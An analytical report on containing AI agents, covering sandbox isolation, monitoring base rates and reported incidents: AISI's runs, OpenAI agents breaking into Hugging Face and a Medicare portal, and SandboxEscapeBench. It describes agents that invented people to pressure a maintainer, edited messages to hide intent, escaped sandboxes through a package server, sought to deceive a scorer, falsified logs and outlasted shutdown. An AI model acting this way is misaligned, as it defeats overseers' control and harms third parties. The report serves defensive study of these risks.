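Auto mode, the automatic judge in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Its performance didn't decline as sessions went on.

Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

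In one case inside Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The judge detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A fixed policy could have done so only if somebody had already listed the right role for that request.

The judge is useful because it can interpret what a user has authorised, but this is also where it makes mistakes. In the real cases of overeager agents that the judge missed, Anthropic found that it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Approving one action doesn't mean approving every similar one either. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits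 outweighed its drawbacks.

Missing context was easier to address. Apollo Research attacked the judge with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action.

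### The AI Security Institute's July runs

In July 2026, AISI tested agents that had internet access so they could download tools, and its *Incident Report* describes what some of them did with that access. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, and did 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked autonomously in virtual machines, and none tried to break out.

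The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the runs, nearly all of them with one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and the table is a poor guide to how often such actions would occur elsewhere.

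AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

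Several conditions made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid contacting people, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI also cannot say when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

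The permission was much broader than its purpose, since downloading tools doesn't require an agent to open accounts, post messages or propose changes to other people's software. A rule that allowed downloads only from a few approved sources would have prevented most of what happened, even if the testers couldn't predict which tools a good solution might use. However, an agent that needed something from an unlisted source would have to ask or give up. AISI now plans to add finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It will also require testers to justify internet access, which was previously the default.

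### A test on real work

Nobody has yet published a test that covers the whole problem. Such a test would need thousands of real requests from a working organisation, with limits on the agent's access set for each request before the agent starts. Independent reviewers would then count how often the limits allowed access the task didn't need and how often they blocked access it did need. Some tasks would have to change along the way, and attackers would have to try to get the limits widened.

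AutoCedar's 89% was measured on fixed written requirements, which are easier to turn into policies than individual open-ended tasks. If the same rate held for those tasks, a company that ran 10,000 a day would get about 1,100 missing or wrong policies. This might be tolerable if nearly all the errors were refusals, so a test should report wrongly refused and wrongly allowed actions separately.

It should also measure how users behave. If better limits reduced the number of approval prompts, users should catch far more than 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and fewer users should switch the checks off. A company could run both measurements on its own staff.

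AISI is well placed to run a smaller version by repeating the July challenge with the faulty prompts corrected, giving some agents open internet access within a closed simulation and others only approved downloads. If the restricted agents solved the challenge about as often and took no unsanctioned actions, that would be good evidence for narrow limits on this kind of task. If they solved it far less often, AISI would know how much of the agents' ability depended on access that nobody could specify in advance.

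## Do sandboxes hold against capable models?

Giving agents open internet access inside a closed simulation is safe only if the simulation stays closed. Every other limit on an agent's access also fails once the agent bypasses the component that enforces it. Developers usually rely on a sandbox to prevent this. But code in a sandbox still runs on a computer, and anything it shares with the rest of that computer is a possible way out.

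### What a sandbox shares with its host

A program that needs to open a file sends a request to a kernel. The main kinds of isolation differ in which kernel handles the request and what the program could reach by compromising that kernel.

| Kind of isolation | What the program gets of its own | What it still shares, and could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | A list of permitted files and operations | The host's kernel |
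| Container | A separate view of files, programs and network | The host's kernel and the software that starts containers |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that handles most requests | gVisor itself and the few host functions it uses |
| Virtual machine | A complete kernel and simulated hardware | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the processor |
| Separate computer | Its own hardware | The network, storage and management systems |
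| Disconnected network | Its own network | Whatever people carry in or out |

With process restrictions, the host's kernel checks each request against the list and carries it out if allowed. A container, such as one made with Docker, hides the host's files from the program, but all containers on the machine share the host's kernel. A single kernel flaw may therefore let a program escape from any of them.

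gVisor, a Google project, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. An attacker has to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. A virtual machine goes further by simulating a whole computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among the virtual machines, while other software imitates disks, screens and network cards. Each imitation is more code to attack, so "micro" virtual machines such as Amazon's Firecracker leave most of them out.

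*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large providers typically use Firecracker or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers. It cites a survey that found more than 200 weaknesses in the software containers depend on. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it as a further layer.

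### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented failure of a sandbox holding capable models. The primary evidence comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the quality of the safeguards and the extent of the damage. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had joined the attack.

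The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of them (22%) in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join those discussions. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. The sandbox therefore faced a much harder test than it would with ordinary customers'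 agents.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use a package server, its own copy of Artifactory. This server could fetch packages from outside, and many runs shared the same login details for it.

Accounts differ on when the agents first got out. Green gives late May, the summary in OpenAI's report starts on 8 July, and Dubach relays a Hugging Face timeline whose first recovered action is dated 9 July. The body of OpenAI's report explains the difference. Agents in training runs first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May. After OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, agents got out through the new one on 8 July.

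| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server, and staff investigate and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
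| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert leads staff to investigate |
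| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. After one agent showed it could read files on a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help.

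The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked computers). They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used an account at another organisation and a customer's application at the cloud company Modal as staging posts.

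Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, the company ran an openly available model on its own computers for this work because AI providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The two primary reports differ on why the agents did this. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online. METR reads the transcripts as showing that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. But they expected the scorer to reject any code obtained by a forbidden method, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They attacked another company partly to get past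 this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this activity three times before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders found that agents in an evaluation were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

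The third time was on 5 July, after the server had crashed. Responders found that agents had administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw the agents had used. But the rebuilt server was still connected to the internet, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Evaluations resumed two days later.

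An alert about an attack on OpenAI itself exposed the whole incident. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in a research cluster.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its own systems, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same agents. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It temporarily blocked all outgoing connections from this research environment and later removed the package server from it. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down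 all runs of the research model and closely related models, but six days later they found another version still running. The training pauses of August and September followed.

### Which boundaries failed

The network filter blocked direct connections to the internet, but it did not control what the package server fetched on an agent's behalf. This was a failure of complete mediation. The server was a confused deputy, because it used its own internet access for agents that had none.

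The boundary between runs failed without any software flaw. Agents needed the shared login only to install packages, but it also let them write files that other agents could read. Least privilege would have prevented this.

The sandbox itself failed on 9 July, when two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around them. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls, which simply barred outside connections, still blocked it. The agent got out only by going back to the package server.

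On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape the package server's container and reach the host machine. Patching the kernel promptly should have prevented that step, but it could not have prevented the earlier steps that relied on unknown flaws in the package server.

The agents may also have damaged the record of what they did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls whose recorded command or result was false, because agents had replaced part of the system that ran the calls. All the cases it found were small tests. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. METR's account gives specific examples from the transcripts, so it is safer to assume that a log is unreliable if the agent can reach the software that produces it.

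### Reach through an allowed service

The package server illustrates a general problem that a list of permitted connections can hide. Suppose two agents, A and B, run in separate sandboxes. In the diagram, an arrow means that one thing can send data to another or make it act:

```
A ──► package server ──► internet
B ──► package server ──► internet
A ──► package server ──► shared storage ──► B
```

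No arrow leads directly from A to the internet or to B, so an administrator who checks only A's own connections will conclude that A is isolated. This is effectively true as long as the server does only its intended job. But if A takes over the server, A can also use all of the server's connections.

Let D(x) be everything that x can connect to directly. The worst-case reach of x, written R(x), is

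R(x) = D(x) ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the members of D(x). For agent A, D(A) contains only the package server, but R(A) contains the server, the internet, the shared storage and B. A sandbox is therefore only as closed as the most widely connected service an agent can take over.

Different designs remove different arrows:

| Design of the package server | What agents can reach in normal use | What they can reach if they take it over |
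|---|---|---|
| Shared by all runs and connected to the internet | Packages | The internet and the other runs |
| Shared by all runs, with packages that staff copy in | Approved packages | The other runs |
| A separate, disconnected server for each run | Approved packages | Nothing further, if the server has its own isolated host |

The safer designs take more work to run. Staff have to choose and update the packages, and an agent that needs a package that isn't on the list has to wait. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents would also have a lot of servers to maintain if each run had its own.

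OpenAI now prohibits "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk work, which is the right rule according to the diagram. Those runs may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well that service is isolated. Even basic services can provide a path to the internet. Green reports that an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September through DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

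Shared storage can connect runs that never overlap in time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents had also replaced a trusted component in that storage with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that another run had used it, but any run that did would have executed the agents' code inside its own sandbox.

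Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. A hijacked agent could leave instructions there that hijack the next one, which is how a computer worm spreads. Separate sandboxes would not stop this if the agents read the same documents.

Limiting which services an agent can reach also doesn't limit what it can do with the services it is allowed to use. CoSAI describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. The purchasing assistant has the same problem with the company's mail server.

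### Measuring escapes from containers

AI models had broken out of test environments before Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench to measure this ability under controlled conditions. They cite a 2024 security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 found a badly configured service and used it to read protected files. They published the benchmark's first results in March 2026.

The benchmark has 18 scenarios. Each is a container with one deliberate weakness, either a bad setting or a known flaw in the kernel or container software. The model can run commands in the container and has to read a file outside it. It is told to escape but not which weakness to look for. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

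Each model made five attempts at each scenario. The first models could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and newer models that came out within two months could use 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
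| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

The last four percentages are calculated from the paper's failure counts, assuming each model made the planned 90 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once in every scenario, and in all 14 of its failed attempts it crashed its own sandbox. In March, the best models had failed every scenario in the two hardest groups. Within a few months, the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing the strongest models.

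Part of the improvement came from larger token budgets, because the later models had 40 times as many tokens. Success in the original tests rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

The results show that capable models can find and use a known weakness in a container, but not how often a well-maintained container has one. The tests had no monitoring to interrupt an attempt and did not cover escapes from virtual machines. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine on a security researcher's own computer, but not from the much smaller Firecracker.

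### Bad construction or too much to attack

One possible explanation for these failures is that the sandboxes were badly built. OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs supports this explanation, as does the late patching that Green criticises. Many of the easier scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench also involve settings that a careful administrator would correct. The benchmark's researchers made such a mistake themselves during development, when they left default login details on the virtual machine outside the container and models found them. In the Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents, internet access was left open by mistake, so the models had no network barrier to break.

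The rival reading is that ordinary software gives a capable model too much to attack, however carefully people configure it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses this conclusion from the Trail of Bits test. The attack surface, which is all the code an attacker can send input to, includes seemingly harmless features such as a simulated screen. The flaws in the package server support this reading because they were unknown, so OpenAI had no patches to install.

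If construction is the problem, a fully patched sandbox with sensible settings should hold, but if attack surface is the problem, some models will still escape through unknown flaws. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show which reading is right, because OpenAI's environment had both bad settings and unknown flaws.

The incident suggests that the two problems are connected. The rule that blocked direct connections held on 9 July, while the package server, which had many features, failed repeatedly. OpenAI did not introduce the server's flaws, but building a sandbox well includes keeping its attack surface small, and OpenAI chose to put a large, shared program with internet access where every agent could attack it.

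### Smaller, proven and separate systems

Firecracker and gVisor reduce the amount of code an agent can attack directly. They also support fewer devices or functions, so some software won't run or will run more slowly. Since the break-in, OpenAI has required code from high-risk agents to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. A second layer helps only if an agent can't defeat both with the same flaw or stolen password.

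Formally verifying a kernel gives stronger evidence than testing that it works as specified. Developers write a precise specification and use software to check a mathematical proof that the code follows it. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux, of which a single computer uses only some. A proof could rule out whole classes of kernel flaws that would break a container's isolation.

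The proof assumes that the processor works as specified, and it doesn't cover every device driver or the services that an administrator lets agents use. If OpenAI had run every sandbox on a verified kernel but kept the same package server, agents could still have reached the internet through that server. Repeating the verification when the code changes also takes a lot of work. Agents need ordinary tools written for Linux, too. A company can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of a verified kernel, but it then has to trust the software that connects the two.

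Physical separation removes the most shared code. An agent on its own computer shares no kernel with other runs that it could exploit, and on a disconnected network it has no route to the internet. But a sandbox usually contains only the agent's tools, while the model runs elsewhere and sends commands over a network. To disconnect the whole system, a developer has to put the model inside too, along with the expensive hardware it runs on.

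People must still bring software into a disconnected network and take results out. A careless employee could carry harmful code across on a disk, and a saved model or report might affect whoever uses it next. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a short test of dangerous abilities than for everyday work. The purchasing assistant would be useless on such a network because its job is to write to suppliers.

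### A test that could decide

A fair test would use sandboxes that independent experts agree are well built, with current patches, no unnecessary permissions and no known flaws. The testers would vary one thing at a time. For example, they could compare a container, gVisor, a micro virtual machine and a verified kernel, first with no outside services and then with a package server. A second barrier would surround each sandbox, as in SandboxEscapeBench. For models this capable, that barrier should be a physically disconnected network.

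Investigators would classify every escape by its cause. If nearly all came from settings the experts had overlooked, better construction would be the priority. If models kept finding unknown flaws in larger systems but not in smaller ones, the argument about attack surface would be correct. OpenAI's September tests revealed both configuration errors and unknown flaws, but the tests ran in the company's own research systems, which were not built for this comparison.

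The number of attempts also matters. If 3,000 independent attempts produced no escapes, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, and a developer that launched 20,000 agents under the same conditions might see 20 escapes. Agents that can communicate don't need that many escapes. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent made a discovery and hundreds of others joined within hours. The test should therefore run agents in large groups as well as alone, and check whether they can find each other.

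## Can misuse of valid access be detected and stopped in time?

An agent such as the purchasing assistant can misuse its access to mail and contracts without escaping from a sandbox. The company then has to notice the misuse in its records and stop the assistant before it does much damage. Both are harder than with a human employee, because the records may look normal and the assistant works much faster.

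### What monitoring tools look for

Detection products use two main methods. One compares activity with a list of known signs of attack, such as the fingerprint of a harmful file or the address of a server criminals use. The other models the normal activity of an account or computer and raises an alert when activity departs from it.

| Tool | What typically raises an alert | What an agent's misuse may look like |
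|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection | A known harmful file, or a program that suddenly encrypts thousands of documents | The approved agent program opening files as usual |
| Data-loss prevention | Card numbers, labelled documents or listed phrases leaving the company | A summary in new words |
| Log analysis, which searches records from many systems together | Repeated failed logins, or one account active in two countries within an hour | Successful requests from the right account at a normal rate |

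These methods often catch a thief with a stolen password, because the thief doesn't know the owner's habits. An agent's behavior is less regular than a person's. After a month of invoices, late deliveries and contract renewals, few actions by the purchasing assistant would look unusual.

Some leaks contain nothing a filter can match. CoSAI describes a "semantic mosaic effect", in which an agent with broad read access draws a sensitive conclusion from many harmless documents without quoting a protected one. For example, travel bookings, meeting titles and a lawyer's invoice might together reveal a planned takeover.

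### Records that would help

An ordinary log of the invoice attack would list three permitted actions by the right account. Recording the user's request, the source of each instruction and the order of the actions would make the problem visible:

| Order | Action in the ordinary log | Employee's request | Likely source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened an invoice | Handle supplier invoices | The employee |
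| 2 | Opened a contract | Handle supplier invoices | The invoice |
| 3 | Sent a message to a new address | Handle supplier invoices | The invoice |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. In a system like CaMeL, the interpreter can trace each action to the step of the plan that produced it. With an ordinary agent, the runtime can record everything the model had read before it acted, but not which sentence caused the action. That record would also copy a lot of confidential mail into the log, which would then need its own protection.

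Records of an agent's actions should come from the runtime, not from the agent's own account. CoSAI warns that people who supervise agents through a chat channel may get a false sense of control. A compromised agent can work in side channels that nobody reads and post a tidy summary in the main one, where an engineer may skim it without checking the code it describes.

### A million actions a day

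Better records don't change the fact that misuse is rare. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

True alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

False alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Chance that an alert is real = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Staff would have to read more than 1,000 alerts to find each real one. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 834 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Staff would probably start dismissing alerts unread. Catching every harmful action would add only one true alert every two days, so reducing false alarms matters far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless actions.

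A company can reduce the load by sorting actions into risk tiers. It might check a high-risk tier of payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and only record the rest. It could also have a second monitor re-check every alert. In the table, the high-risk tier is assumed to have 20,000 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
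|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Check only the high-risk tier | 8.6 | 200 |
| Check every action, then re-check the alerts | 9.0 | 100 |

The last row also assumes that the second monitor has the same error rates and fails independently of the first, which is optimistic if both use similar models. The tiers add about one missed action a day, but an attacker who knew them could try to take only actions that go unchecked.

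Automatic blocking removes the queue of alerts but interrupts legitimate work. If a typical task takes 50 actions and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 40% of tasks will hit at least one wrong block. If the monitor blocks only actions in the high-risk tier, which average one per task, about 1% of tasks will. Blocking also lets attackers halt the company's agents if they can trigger false alarms. Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warns in its guidance that automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new attack paths.

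### Judging the whole task

A monitoring model can evaluate a whole task instead of each action separately. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions in order, then estimates how well the actions fit the request. If the fit falls below a threshold, ordinary software pauses the agent or alerts a person. For example, the purchasing assistant normally opens contracts and writes to new addresses, but doing both while handling an invoice that mentions neither is suspicious. A classifier that checks one input at a time doesn't have that history.

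Judging whole tasks instead of single actions also eases the base-rate problem, because there are fewer items to judge. If agents take a million actions a day and each task has 50 actions, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the 20,000 tasks would raise about 200 false alarms a day. To stop harm, though, the monitor has to judge a task before the agent finishes it, using only the actions taken so far. It can also misjudge what the user wanted, and a capable agent may spread harmful work over several tasks or describe its actions misleadingly.

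CoSAI proposes an "oversight agent" whose only job is to monitor other agents and contain any that misbehave. Products of this kind, sold as "agent detection and response", are at an early stage, and their standards are unfinished.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

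Here the AI was the attackers' instrument and not a victim's own agent, but valid access mattered in two ways. The attackers had working accounts with Anthropic, and inside the victims' networks Claude used genuine credentials that it had collected there. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work:

| Stage | What Claude did | What the human operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
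| Finding a way in | Explored the networks and looked for weaknesses | Approved the move to a break-in |
| Moving through a network | Tested stolen credentials and worked out what they opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched it and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests, and had divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

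Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It was well placed to find the pattern because it could compare requests aimed at many victims, while each victim could examine only its own network. A provider can't make this comparison when attackers run an openly available model on their own computers.

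There are good reasons to doubt how autonomous the campaign was. Anthropic's report doesn't name victims or include technical indicators that other defenders could look for in their logs, so outsiders cannot use it to check the attribution or the 80–90% estimate. People approved each major step, although Anthropic calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention". Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also argues that defenders need the same abilities, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells them.

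### Eighty-eight days at Medicare

In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The agent used no account or password. It was free to use the portal's public pages, but a flaw in them let it go further and obtain internal files and non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament, using eastern Australian time:

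| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in its daily check | 84 |
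| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. It was still 18 June in the United States at the time.

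OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the access after 54 days and took another 29 to report it, while Services Australia closed the portal in less than six days. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports.

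Services Australia learned of the access only from OpenAI's email, which nobody noticed for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that auditors had previously rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

OpenAI seems to have detected a later improper access much faster, though this is one case, described by the company itself. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. He said this allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of the access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

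In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29-day delay after discovery, but shortening the 54 days before discovery requires better monitoring.

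### How quickly attacks now move

AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

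These figures describe tasks that a model completes 80% of the time within a fairly low token limit. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure their progress well. The figures measure how much work a model can do alone, not how quickly it works.

Attack times on AISI's simulated networks give more information about how long defenders have to respond. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, a company network with stronger security and no planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6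 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The network's automated endpoint protection did not prevent the break-ins. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own defences, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. There was also no security team to respond. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would fare against competent defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made the same point in comments reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

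Haigh nevertheless advised organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Australia's Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. According to a government advisory described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, attack timelines have shrunk from days to hours. The starting points, years in one case and days in the other, are too far apart to describe the same thing, and neither article explains how the times were measured. Both support Haigh's call for faster fixes but are poor evidence for any particular deadline.

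Checking a security inbox once a day is too slow for attacks like these. The email about the Medicare portal went unread for more than twice the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

### What it takes to stop an agent

A response is fast enough if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

For the last step on the left, someone has to revoke the agent's access, halt every copy and undo what the agents changed.

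Revoking a token doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A one-hour token could work for up to an hour after its owner revokes it. Tokens that last five minutes reduce the delay, but agents need new ones every few minutes, so a fault in the issuing system would soon stop all the agents. Staff also have to find any passwords the agent copied and any accounts it created.

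Stopping every copy of an agent requires a complete list of what is running, including scheduled jobs and agents that other agents started. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's shutdown missed one version of its research model. Cutting off the agents' network access first can limit the harm while staff look for the remaining copies. The model's provider could stop serving the model, but this would interrupt service for every other customer using it.

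Staff can restore deleted files and altered records from backups if the agent could not reach the backups. They should remove the agent's access first, or it may make the same changes again. Staff cannot recall a contract once it reaches an outsider, so the company could hold messages to new addresses for ten minutes. This would give a monitor time to judge the whole task without asking anyone to approve each message.

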